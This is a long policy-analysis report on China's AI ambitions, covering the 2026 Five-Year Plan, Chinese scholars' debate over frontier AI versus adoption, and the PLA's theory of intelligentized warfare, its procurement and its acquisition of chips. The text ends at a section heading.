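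The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, puts AI back among the elements of national strength. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced fields. In EUCLERA's English version, China is to make a leap by 2035 in its economic, technological and defence capabilities and its "overall national strength", meaning comprehensive national power (CNP). In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun says that at the time of the previous plan, five years earlier, Chinese science officials still felt they were catching up with the United States.

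The plan's chapters on AI support both wide adoption and advanced research. They tell officials to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" and devote most of one chapter to AI Plus. A shorter passage on algorithms commits China to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but sets no date or budget. Planners are also to study the feasibility of very large computing clusters, which matter most to companies that train the strongest models. None of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030. This target is "anticipatory", meaning that planners expect it to be met but do not bind officials to deliver it. The target for grain capacity, by contrast, is binding.

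The defence chapters call for unmanned and intelligent combat forces, the means to counter such forces, and an "intelligent military system" that makes more use of data. The passage on military-civilian sharing is now headed "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" instead of "military-civilian integration", but its contents are similar. The armed forces are to get a better channel for adopting advanced civilian technology, military and civilian standards are to become compatible, and all major infrastructure must meet defence requirements. The plan does not specify whether that includes data centres. If it does, foreign inspectors checking an agreement on military AI could not assume that any large Chinese computing site was purely civilian.

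### The strongest models or the widest use

Chinese scholars agree that AI produces power but disagree about how. Gao Wen, who now directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, argued for pursuing frontier AI in an essay in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 24 February 2025 (reposted by the technology site Laoyaoba). Gao calls scientific and technological strength the core element in measuring CNP, and AI the strategic high ground in competition between great powers. Gao writes that the world is moving from "weak" AI, which does particular tasks, to "strong" AI with general abilities, and that whoever makes this breakthrough first will control future development. Gao expects large models to remain the main route to strong AI.

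The essay carried more weight than an ordinary newspaper column. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put it on the May reading list for staff and students, though as optional reading, below compulsory texts that were mostly Xi's speeches and activities. Its main claim needs more argument, because arriving first gives lasting control only if others cannot catch up, and Gao does not explain what would stop them. Gao's advice is broader than the claim suggests and includes open-source models and wider use of AI in industry.

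Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing, argued for adopting AI in a September 2025 essay. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's quest for immortality, in which the believer waits for sudden enlightenment. Di likens Chinese AI to a master craftsman who improves with practice in mines, ports, hospitals and even on battlefields. One of Di's examples is MegaRobo, a Chinese company that earned good profits by automating laboratory experiments for drug and chip makers.

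Di argues that the contest between China and the United States will be decided by control of markets outside the two countries, where more than six billion people live. The side that gathers data and earns money there will, in Di's view, improve its AI faster. Di therefore wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese cars, robots, medical systems and even military systems abroad, at a loss if necessary. Di calls this "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao's phrase for building up strength in rural areas before taking on the cities.

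Di wants Chinese developers to give their models away, but a company in Brazil that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers sends neither data nor money to China. The plan works only if free models lead customers to paid Chinese products and services. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, writes in her introduction to the English translation that China may also have an AI bubble, although Di expects only the American one to burst.

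Di also suspected that AI might approach superhuman ability without ever reaching it. That looks much less likely at the end of 2026, after a year in which AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A better argument for adoption is that the United States and China are close in AI. Di judged in 2025 that the United States was only slightly ahead. A small lead leaves the leader little time to turn it into power, unless AI starts to improve itself so fast that even a short head start becomes decisive.

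Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for adoption in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. He argues that the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every branch of industry, and that leading the world in electrical or chemical inventions mattered less. Ding finds Chinese thinkers receptive to this view of history. A commentary on the website of Study Times, a Central Party School publication, attributes Britain's lead in productivity to the first industrial revolution and the American lead to the second.

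Ding nonetheless thought China was poor at adoption. In 2018 Chinese companies used cloud computing at less than half the American rate, and a 2020 study found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized firms had begun projects using data-based prediction. Rules on data and censorship made both cloud services and chatbots harder to offer. These figures predate AI Plus, which targets this weakness, so they show how low adoption was beforehand but not whether the policy is working.

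The disagreement affects what kind of deal with the United States would be acceptable. An official who shares Gao's view would see a limit on the most powerful models as giving up the chance of permanent leadership. If Di is right, China would lose much less from such a limit, but it would lose a great deal from restrictions on selling AI abroad.

### Energy, talent and political system against a shortage of chips

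Writers on both sides claim similar advantages for China. Yicai's *China Has Advantages in Energy, Talent, and System in AI Era* (2026), an opinion article by Cheng Shi and Xu Jie of the bank ICBC International, reports that in 2024 China installed 61 per cent of the world's new solar capacity and 69 per cent of its new wind capacity, and that onshore wind power cost 2.9 US cents per kilowatt-hour. A national programme directs computing work to the western provinces, where energy is cheap. In 2020 China also produced more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the next two countries combined.

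The third advantage is the political system, by which Cheng and Xu mean the state's ability to coordinate ministries, build a national computing network and have its banks and funds invest for longer than private investors would. Xi refers to the same ability with the slogan "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", in CSET's translation, which means concentrating the country's resources on a few goals. Di is less sure that organization will be enough. Di predicts that AI will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, and that governments will end up paying off whichever groups frighten them most. Di therefore expects the great power whose institutions adapt fastest to have an advantage, but does not assume that it will be China.

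Talent is the least secure of the three. Di expects the United States to have fewer but better researchers and China to have a much longer "bench", and fears that American salaries will draw away the best Chinese researchers. Di attributes China's strength in algorithms to inborn ethnic aptitudes, but offers little evidence beyond photographs of mathematics prize-winners and AI teams. Cheng and Xu's count of graduates is better evidence, although an engineering graduate may know nothing about AI. Ding reported that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States.

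Advanced chips are a widely acknowledged weakness. The State Council listed them as one in 2017, Gao names computing resources among the main challenges, and Xi raised the issue again in 2025. The Five-Year Plan puts AI first among eight frontier fields, and the first AI task it lists is developing high-performance AI chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, read Xi's remarks as a direct response to American controls and to a fear that falling behind in AI would threaten China's existence.

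Di concedes that China is relatively weak in computing power, and Arcesati also puts the United States ahead. Di argues that this shortage pushed Chinese developers to compensate with better algorithms, and gives DeepSeek as the best example. Di also says the United States is short of electricity because its generation has grown slowly for years.

China's energy advantage can only partly offset its shortage of chips. Cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips, but not for having too few of them. Di thought American restrictions had backfired by pushing China to build its own supply chain, and forecast a Chinese "counterattack" in chips within five years.

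### Spreading Chinese AI abroad

The Five-Year Plan follows part of Di's route into foreign markets. In EUCLERA's translation, the planners want to explore building computing infrastructure overseas, to develop open-source technology for the whole world, and to set up a platform for AI cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and construction in other countries. Di sees a contest for markets, but the planners promise "equal rights, mutual trust, diversity, and shared benefits".

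For chips and basic software, by contrast, Xi asked in 2025 for systems that are "autonomously controllable", which means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. If both policies succeeded, other countries would rely on Chinese AI, and China would supply its own chips and basic software for it.

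## The Science of Military Strategy of 2020 and the theory of intelligentized warfare

The State Council's 2017 AI plan devoted a single paragraph to defence and did not explain how AI would help to win a battle. PLA theorists have since written extensively on that question, and in August 2020 the National Defense University included some of their ideas in a revision of *Science of Military Strategy*, its textbook for senior officers. Much of the detail on how people and machines would fight together comes from less authoritative texts, mainly signed articles in *PLA Daily* and books by individual officers and engineers.

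### What the 2020 revision added

The 2020 revision has 452 pages, ten more than the 2017 one, and one new chapter, on joint logistics. Wuthnow compared the two for China Brief and found that the drafting team cited a shift in the "form of warfare" from informatization towards intelligentization as one reason for the revision.

"Form of warfare" is a technical term in Chinese strategy. The Finnish researchers Puranen and Kukkola (2025) explain in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* that the military strategic guidelines rest on two judgements: which form of war prevails, and in which direction the PLA should mainly prepare to fight. Under the current guidelines, the form is informatized warfare and the direction is towards Taiwan and the South China Sea.

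The Science of Military Strategy of 2020 does not name a new form of war. A new passage in its chapter on war planning still refers to "informatized local wars", but adds that their intelligentized features are becoming steadily more apparent. The chapter on the navy discussed mechanized and informatized equipment in the 2017 edition, and the 2020 edition also calls for research on "intelligentized equipment". The 2020 edition also changes the "basic operational form", the dominant way of fighting, from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", in which forces would coordinate across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive domain", meaning what people perceive and believe.

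Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) calls the 2020 textbook a "decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized warfare the PLA's dominant idea of future conflict. Wuthnow concluded that the book was "not a fundamental rethinking" of strategy. Wuthnow's view fits the text better, since the book keeps the old name for the wars it describes and treats AI as a growing feature of them.

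### Why data and algorithms would decide battles

The theory of intelligentized warfare starts from a Marxist view of history. A contributor to *PLA Daily* opened an article in October 2026 with Engels's remark that technical advances, once armies use them, force changes in the way of fighting, often against the commanders' will. Li Minghai of the National Defense University applies this idea to successive stages of society. Iida's survey of dozens of PLA texts, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, summarizes his argument. Farming societies fought with spears and swords, industrial societies with tanks and aircraft, and information societies with networks. In the "intelligent age", AI takes over calculation from the human brain, so Li expects warfare to change again.

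PLA theorists also hold that each form of warfare has its own kind of "supremacy". In mechanized war it was firepower and manoeuvre, and in informatized war it was information, or seeing more than the enemy. Sensors now collect far more data than any staff can read, so the advantage goes to the side that turns its data into sound decisions sooner. Theorists call this "supremacy of intelligence" (*zhizhiquan*). According to Puranen and Kukkola, it depends on having better algorithms and data than the enemy, and on disrupting the thinking of the people on the other side.

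*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), from the American research organization CNA, adds computing power to the list. Jamestown Foundation's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* quotes Li Minghai's prediction that war will change from a "clash of systems" into an "algorithm game". Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarizes a January 2026 *PLA Daily* article that still lists data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive factors in combat.

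Theorists disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is the highest stage of informatized warfare or a revolution comparable to mechanization. Iida attributes the disagreement to their different expectations of AI. Those who expect it to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon predict a new kind of war, while those who expect it to remain an assistant see continuity. Iida found nobody in the PLA debate who thought the effect would be small.

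### Shortening the cycle of observing, deciding and acting

PLA authors use the American term "OODA loop" for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that commanders repeat in battle. A side that completes the cycle faster makes its enemy respond to a situation that has already changed. Dong Jianmin argued in China National Defense Daily in 2019 that human brains and senses cannot keep up with the volume of battlefield information, so decisions left to commanders alone will come too late.

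In a hypothetical case, a force needs one minute to detect a missile launcher, six to sort the data and identify the launcher, two for an officer to decide and one to strike. This ten-minute cycle is too slow to hit a launcher that moves away after five minutes. If AI cuts the sorting and identification to a few seconds, the cycle takes about four minutes, which is fast enough. The officer's decision then takes up half of the cycle, so any large further gain in speed has to come from shortening it. PLA authors who want people to approve each strike therefore have to accept a slower cycle than that of an enemy who doesn't require approval.

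Speed is also of little use if commanders have a false picture of the battlefield. A contributor to *PLA Daily* warned in November 2026 that faster calculation and wider surveillance had embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain, rather than removing it.

### How system confrontation picks targets

PLA theorists see a modern force as an "operation system" of sensors, weapons and command posts joined by networks. Puranen and Kukkola explain that the aim in war is to paralyse the enemy's system, which does not require destroying all its troops. Planners therefore look for critical nodes, such as radars and command posts, and for the flows of information between them. They can attack these with missiles, cyberattacks, jamming or psychological pressure.

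Planners choose targets based on what depends on them. If eight missile launchers rely on one radar, a single hit on the radar can disable all eight, while destroying the launchers themselves takes at least eight hits. But an enemy with a spare radar can reconnect the launchers, so planners must find the new radar and strike again. Theorists want to use AI for this repeated search. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) describes Chinese plans for "battlefield perception systems" that would turn sensor data into lists of targets for commanders.

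The same method would work against China. Bassler and Noon think intelligentization would make the PLA's decision-making highly centralized and so possibly vulnerable. They recommend that the United States study how to attack it. Li Minghai, however, thinks a "cloud brain" linking scattered units could quickly rebuild its network after a cyberattack and continue making decisions.

### How commanders and machines would share decisions

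In informatized warfare, computers help commanders by collecting and passing on information. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors expect a "command brain" to replace this arrangement, with people and machines making decisions together. A commander would state a broad objective, and the system would offer several plans to choose from and develop. Li Minghai calls such a system a "digital staff".

The clearest division of authority comes from Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, writing in *PLA Daily* in 2019. They sort decisions by level:

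- **Tactical.** AI should hold command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow. People should take direct command when the situation is politically sensitive or complex, or the objective is unusual.
- **Campaign.** Commanders can hand over part of the planning, the assignment of duties, the choice of targets and the allocation of resources.
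- **Strategic.** People keep control of personnel, of when combat starts and ends, and of weapons that could cause mass casualties. AI only assists, however good it becomes.

Other authors would give machines more control. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng's 2021 book predicts that AI will handle routine tasks until about 2030, that drones will fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s, and that general AI will command whole formations at some undefined later date. By contrast, Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces wrote in 2019 that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare" because machines cannot surpass human creativity. Wang's argument has weakened as AI has improved, but Yuan's case for human authority over war and peace does not depend on machines being less capable than people.

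Iida found no consensus on the question, or even on a Chinese term for joint decisions by people and machines. In July 2026 a contributor to *PLA Daily* was still calling for a form of command and control suited to the intelligent age.

### What unmanned forces would do

Li Fenglei, of a state missile manufacturer's research institute, expects machines to fight at the front while people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. The case for this is partly economic. A drone needs no pressurized cockpit, and its makers can copy software from one machine to the next, whereas each new pilot needs years of training. Drones also tolerate cold, radiation and sharp turns that would disable a crew.

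Drone swarms are the most popular application. Dozens or even thousands of cheap drones would fly together, some scouting, some jamming and some attacking, and the rest would continue if the enemy shot some down. The defender might use up expensive missiles on them. PLA authors also propose crewed fighters that direct accompanying drones, and tiny armed drones to assassinate enemy leaders.

Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University argued in 2018 that autonomous weapons would reduce the casualties and expense of war, and therefore lower the threshold for starting one. Pang thought that great powers might fight limited wars between robots at sea or in deserts, and find escalation easier to manage because few people would die. This is among the more worrying ideas in the literature, because a government that has lost a fleet of robots may still feel that it has lost a war, and could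 keep fighting.

### The enemy's judgement as a battlefield

If victory goes to the side that decides better and faster, a force can win by improving its own decisions or by disrupting the enemy's. PLA theorists call the second approach "cognitive domain operations". The main targets are the enemy's senior decision-makers, because confused or frightened commanders slow down even a force with excellent machines. Li Yi wrote in People's Daily in 2020 that these operations aim to remove the enemy's ability to resist by damaging commanders' decision-making and will.

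*PLA Daily* published proposals in 2023 for targeting the public as well. They compared information to ammunition that planners should shape for each target. Planners would use browsing histories and shopping records to learn what people respond to, as Western advertisers do, and then send them fabricated images through the recommendation algorithms on their devices. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would analyse public opinion and write the disinformation.

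The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* also covers the defensive side, with a new section on wartime "political work", the Party's effort to keep its own troops loyal and break the enemy's resolve. It describes enemy psychological warfare and attempts to make soldiers defect as "increasingly intense".

Some of the claims are fanciful. Dong Jianmin writes about controlling an enemy's thoughts and consciousness, which no known technique can do. Targeted disinformation is a more modest proposal that needs no new science. It can also begin long before any fighting, and Puranen and Kukkola find that Chinese authors expect the boundary between war and peace to blur.

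### A sea blockade from sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case that shows how these ideas fit together, China blockades an island and an opposing navy sends a convoy to break through. Where Yuan and colleagues give a rule for dividing authority, the table follows it.

| Stage | What machines do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the blockade | Forecast supplies and enemy responses | **A person**: national leaders |
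| 2. Searching | Drones scout ahead of crewed early-warning aircraft and relay communications | AI assigns the drones within the commander's plan |
| 3. Identifying | AI combines sensor data, separates warships from merchant ships and marks the nodes the convoy depends on | AI, with checks by staff if time allows |
| 4. Planning | AI drafts several plans of attack | **A person**: the commander states the aim and picks a plan |
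| 5. Opening fire | AI matches weapons to targets | **A person**, because this starts combat |
| 6. Attacking | Decoys draw fire while a swarm strikes the convoy's radars and command ship | AI steers the swarm |
| 7. Defending the fleet | AI fires interceptors at incoming missiles | AI, unless the situation is sensitive or complex |
| 8. Ending combat | Assess the damage | **A person**: national leaders |

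The sixth stage draws on a January 2026 People's Daily article, which Chinascope also summarizes. The article describes an opponent wasting firepower on decoys while the real forces use the gaps in its defences. Cognitive operations would run through all eight stages, targeting the convoy's commander and public opinion in the country that sent it.

The seventh stage is the hardest. A low-flying missile that appears on a ship's radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres a second, and in 33 seconds at three times that speed. Yuan's group would let AI respond because an officer may be too slow. But a blockade is politically sensitive and complex, since it involves neutral merchant ships and perhaps airliners, so under the group's exception a person should take command. The crew cannot follow both rules in the time available. Officers could limit automatic fire beforehand to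 objects that behave like missiles, but they would then be making the human decision hours before the shot.

At the fourth stage the commander has formal authority but chooses among plans drafted by a machine, based on a picture assembled by a machine. An error at the third stage could mislead everyone who makes decisions afterwards.

### The claim that China can leap ahead

Chinese theorists see intelligentization as a rare chance for "leapfrog development". They reason that a new form of warfare reduces the value of equipment bought for the old one. The United States has spent decades building up large warships and advanced fighters. Many Chinese authors expect combinations of people and cheap drones to replace these, in which case China would not need to match them. Wang Li, of a state electronics company, argues that the first power to achieve a technological breakthrough will dictate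 the rules of war. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the 2020 textbook makes the boldest claim, that if China moved first, it could challenge American dominance with only a small share of its forces intelligentized.

If the theorists are right, an index of comprehensive national power that counts tanks and warheads overstates American power. But they also describe the United States as the front runner in intelligentized warfare, so China would have to overtake it in the new form of war as well as avoid competing in the old one. If a small intelligentized force is enough to upset the balance, the United States could build one too, and it already has far more older weapons than China to support that force.

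Bassler and Noon think the likely result may be parity, with neither side gaining a decisive advantage. The American armed forces are working on a similar project to connect the sensors and weapons of all their services. Bassler and Noon also quote one Chinese author who expects Star Wars to "become a reality".

### Does the PLA overrate AI?

Some American experts say that Chinese theorists exaggerate what AI can do and overlook its weaknesses. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, tested this claim in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) by surveying all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in 2023. Takagi found that 132 dealt with intelligentization or military AI. These articles pointed to four main uses: military decision-making (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), cognitive domain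 operations (14) and battlefield awareness (10). Others discussed training, logistics and weapons development.

Some of the optimism rested on thin evidence. One argument was that AI would probably surpass most commanders because it had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam. But the bar exam does not test the ability to respond to an opponent who changes tactics.

Takagi nevertheless concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and limits of AI. Contributors described risks such as loss of control and accidental escalation, as well as fundamental technical problems for the theory. Battlefield data arrive unlabelled, and enemy deception mixes false data with true, so methods that worked for speech recognition or self-driving cars may fail in war. Several contributors also doubted that language models could give useful answers on military subjects missing from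 their training data.

The charge of ignorance fails, but Takagi still sees a risk of overestimation, because many PLA authors expect a new form of warfare to make the old problems irrelevant. One compares these problems to the manure that 300,000 horses left on London's streets until cars replaced carriages. PLA authors also like to say that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

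The comparison with London is poor because an enemy who feeds false data to a machine will keep adapting to whatever machine comes next, which horses did not do when the motor car replaced them. Takagi gives a better example. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing alone could win wars, and defenders responded with radar and anti-aircraft guns. But Takagi also recalls that Germany defeated France in 1940 with fewer and weaker tanks, because its officers had found a new way to use them while the technology was young. Takagi leaves open which precedent the PLA will follow.

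The survey has limits. Xi had stressed intelligentization at the Party congress in October 2022, so authors had a political reason to write about it in 2023. Takagi says the concept was absent from the 2017 congress, but Xi's report that year included it. More importantly, Takagi counts the articles that favour each use but not those that express doubts, so the survey does not establish whether the doubters are a minority. Language models have also improved greatly since 2023, which weakens the doubts about what they can answer, but the problem of enemy deception remains.

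### What is distinctively Chinese

American officers also wrote about algorithms, swarms and OODA loops, so it helps to compare China with Russia, another rival of the United States. Puranen and Kukkola studied Chinese and Russian military writing from January 2014 to October 2024 and grouped its claims about AI into six core assumptions for China and seven for Russia. Writers in both countries expect AI to transform command, speed up strikes and reward whoever moves first, and both measure themselves against American forces.

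Russian and Chinese writers differ on how far AI will change warfare. Russian writers generally give AI a supporting role in command and do not usually endorse merging human and machine judgement, while Chinese writers treat "hybrid intelligence" as the future norm. Chinese writers also predict that armies will reorganize into shifting groups of people and drones, which Russian writers hardly discuss. Russian writers often describe AI as multiplying the effect of existing weapons, by five to fifteen times in some estimates. They also connect it closely with nuclear deterrence and national sovereignty, and tend to see a threat where Chinese writers see an opportunity.

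Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain its more ambitious vision. Experience of war may also matter. The invasion of Ukraine has returned Russian theorists' attention to winning large conventional wars. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its theorists have had no comparable test of their ideas.

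## Xi's 2026 call for an intelligent military and how far the forces have followed the theory

The PLA has fought no recent war that would test the theory, so outsiders have to use its leaders' orders, its units' purchases and its public displays to judge how far it has followed the theory. Xi gave new orders on 30 July 2026, when he chaired a Politburo study session on military modernization two days before the PLA's anniversary.

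### Xi's instructions to the Politburo

Sun Zheng, of the CMC's strategic planning office, gave the lecture. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi then called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", further work on the network that connects the forces, and the gradual creation of "an intelligent military system". The March Five-Year Plan had already used that last phrase. Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions and said that combat capability remained the standard for judging modernization.

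In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, all this follows a longer passage on politics, in which Xi demanded absolute Party leadership, a "rectification" of thinking in the ranks, more action against corruption and closer supervision of major projects. He repeated the 2027 centenary goal but did not define the intelligent military system or give a date for it.

The war in Iran had probably added urgency. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, *PLA Daily* called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" after the American and Israeli campaign, and described the campaign as the first use of AI across the whole cycle of operations.

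### Two articles in *China Military Science*

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on two articles in the latest issue of *China Military Science*, the Academy journal that Morris had thought was no longer publicly available. A Ukrainian version on the news site Internetua (2026) names one author as Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University (the spelling is a transliteration from Ukrainian). Zhu wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data and display the battlefield in real time. Algorithms would draft the best plans, and AI would automate decisions during combat. Zhu expects cognitive warfare to be the core of advanced combat power.

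In the other article, scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) argue that people and machines should make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. Their proposal is closer to the "digital staff" of earlier PLA writing than to Zhu's automated decisions. Yuan Yun's group at the Academy would have allowed automated decisions only in air, missile and network defence.

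Zhu also argues that China can gain large strategic advantages from fairly small investments if it concentrates on hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. China has already made progress on the missiles, announcing in July that one of its smaller destroyers had launched the YJ-20, an advanced hypersonic weapon. But Zhu describes the combat data and the automated decisions as things the PLA must still acquire.

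### What PLA units ask companies to build

PLA units advertise many of their smaller needs in public calls for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and targeting. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select the notices from a larger set, had a model translate them, and then read a large share themselves.

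Many of the requests match the theory of intelligentized warfare. Theorists want to find the critical nodes of an enemy's system, and units asked for software to recognize submarines by sound, calculate satellite orbits and track ships by combining data from several sensors. Theorists also want machines to coordinate unmanned forces, and one unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances over 200 miles. For cognitive operations, another unit asked for a deepfake system that could swap faces in videos and use material in at least ten languages.

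Other requests are more about security and discipline. One covered over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones for a single security system. Others were for software that could check phones for signs of gambling or search the online records of thousands of people, who may have been the PLA's own personnel.

Most of the notices had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely and expects some projects to fail. Their total of 9,000 is generous because it includes data collection and hardware that might be used for AI. The notices are no longer online, and the team did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations. The team acknowledges that a request does not show whether a supplier built a working system or a unit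 adopted it.

More recent procurement notices often name commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes two requests for DeepSeek-based systems, one from August 2025 for translating documents and analysing flight paths, and another for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. The Jamestown Foundation found that several defence companies had won contracts for AI tools on a PLA procurement platform. These contracts are stronger evidence than requests because companies have agreed to build the tools.

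In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarizes the findings. The committees found that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, but did not disclose what the visitors discussed. The committees also cite a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. Their source is probably the Anhui notice again, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence on that point.

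### How the military gets its chips

The PLA wants American chips as well as Chinese software. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and announced the study in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Over 540 of the records name a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177. The A800, a version that complied with the rules for about a year, appears in 70, and the more powerful H100 in 58.

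These figures include attempted as well as completed purchases. The Wire China describes the 540 as cases in which units "sought out" particular models, and WireScreen reports failed tenders and shortages. Some deals were large, however. NUDT, which has been on an American trade blacklist since 2015, awarded a 396 million yuan (about $55 million) contract for a cluster of 474 machines.

WireScreen concludes that export controls made chips more expensive and harder to get but did not cut off the supply. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands. The Joint Logistics Support Force signed a 20-million-yuan agreement to rent computing time from a commercial company, which involves no shipment that customs officers could stop.

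Bloomberg reported that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces had tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. The institutions involved included Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which both belong to a group of defence-oriented universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". Bloomberg published its report on the day WireScreen released its study, so the two may draw on the same records.

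A unit needs far fewer chips to use a model than a company needs to train one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run models that included a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold the model and 16 could hold eight copies. McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA directly when its units acquire them and indirectly when it uses models that Chinese companies trained on them. They think controls that slow those companies would ultimately hamper the PLA too. They also found many notices that required Chinese technology, and say they cannot judge how much the PLA relies on American chips.

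Chinese military researchers can also benefit from American technology by training Chinese systems on the answers of American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers had done this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Papers and patents show what researchers tried, but not what reached the forces.

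### Equipment on parade and systems in the news

At a military parade in September 2025, the PLA prominently displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany piloted jets, according to The Decoder. A parade shows that China can build such vehicles, but not how they perform without a human operator or under enemy jamming.

The command systems are harder to assess. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes an "intelligent strike planning system", unveiled days after Xi's speech, that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI agent for battalion headquarters that reportedly makes decisions 43 per cent faster than people. That figure comes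 from a paper by the system's developers and does not measure the quality of the decisions.

The Pentagon's annual report on China, released in December 2025, found that Chinese companies and universities made progress in 2024 that "narrowed the performance gap" with leading American models, according to DefenseScoop. This finding concerns the civilian technology that the PLA can draw on, not how well the PLA uses it.

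### Technical obstacles that Chinese experts name

Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET covered the obstacles that Chinese experts described in journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Authors from a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considered an overstatement even then.

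*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. By then, PLA authors were concentrating on logistics and on speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

| Obstacle | Chinese experts in 2020–2022 | Later evidence |
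|---|---|---|
| Data | Too little combat data; some naval records still on paper | Wang and colleagues still found complaints of scarcity in 2024–2025 |
| Algorithms | AI suited only to narrow tasks, and hard to explain or trust | Units now order general language models, but PLA authors still call algorithms insufficient |
| Chips | Few articles raised the subject, as most predated the October 2022 controls | Units pay intermediaries, rent computing time or specify Chinese chips |
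| Sensors and communications | Chinese sensors well below the best; links too weak for drone video | Probasco and colleagues found many requests for software to combine sensor data |
| Testing | Weak standards and evaluation | Xi asked for rigorous combat-oriented testing in July 2026 |
| Officers | Outside the scope of Bresnick's study | Wang and colleagues found concern that commanders know too little about AI |

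The complaint about algorithms is the most outdated. Language models have far surpassed the systems that experts were describing in 2022 when they wrote that AI could not reason beyond calculation. PLA units can now download strong Chinese models and run them on their own isolated networks.

The shortage of combat data is the hardest problem. Chinese experts pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of war. They proposed simulations, techniques that learn from small samples, and help from commercial companies. But simulations are expensive, and a simulated enemy acts only in ways its designers thought of. A stronger language model does not remove the shortage, because its training data also includes no war between modern Chinese and American forces.

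Short deadlines make the testing problem worse. A supplier with three months to deliver has little time to find out how a system fails. That is acceptable for a prototype but dangerous if a unit starts to rely on the system.

### Joint command, political control and the purges

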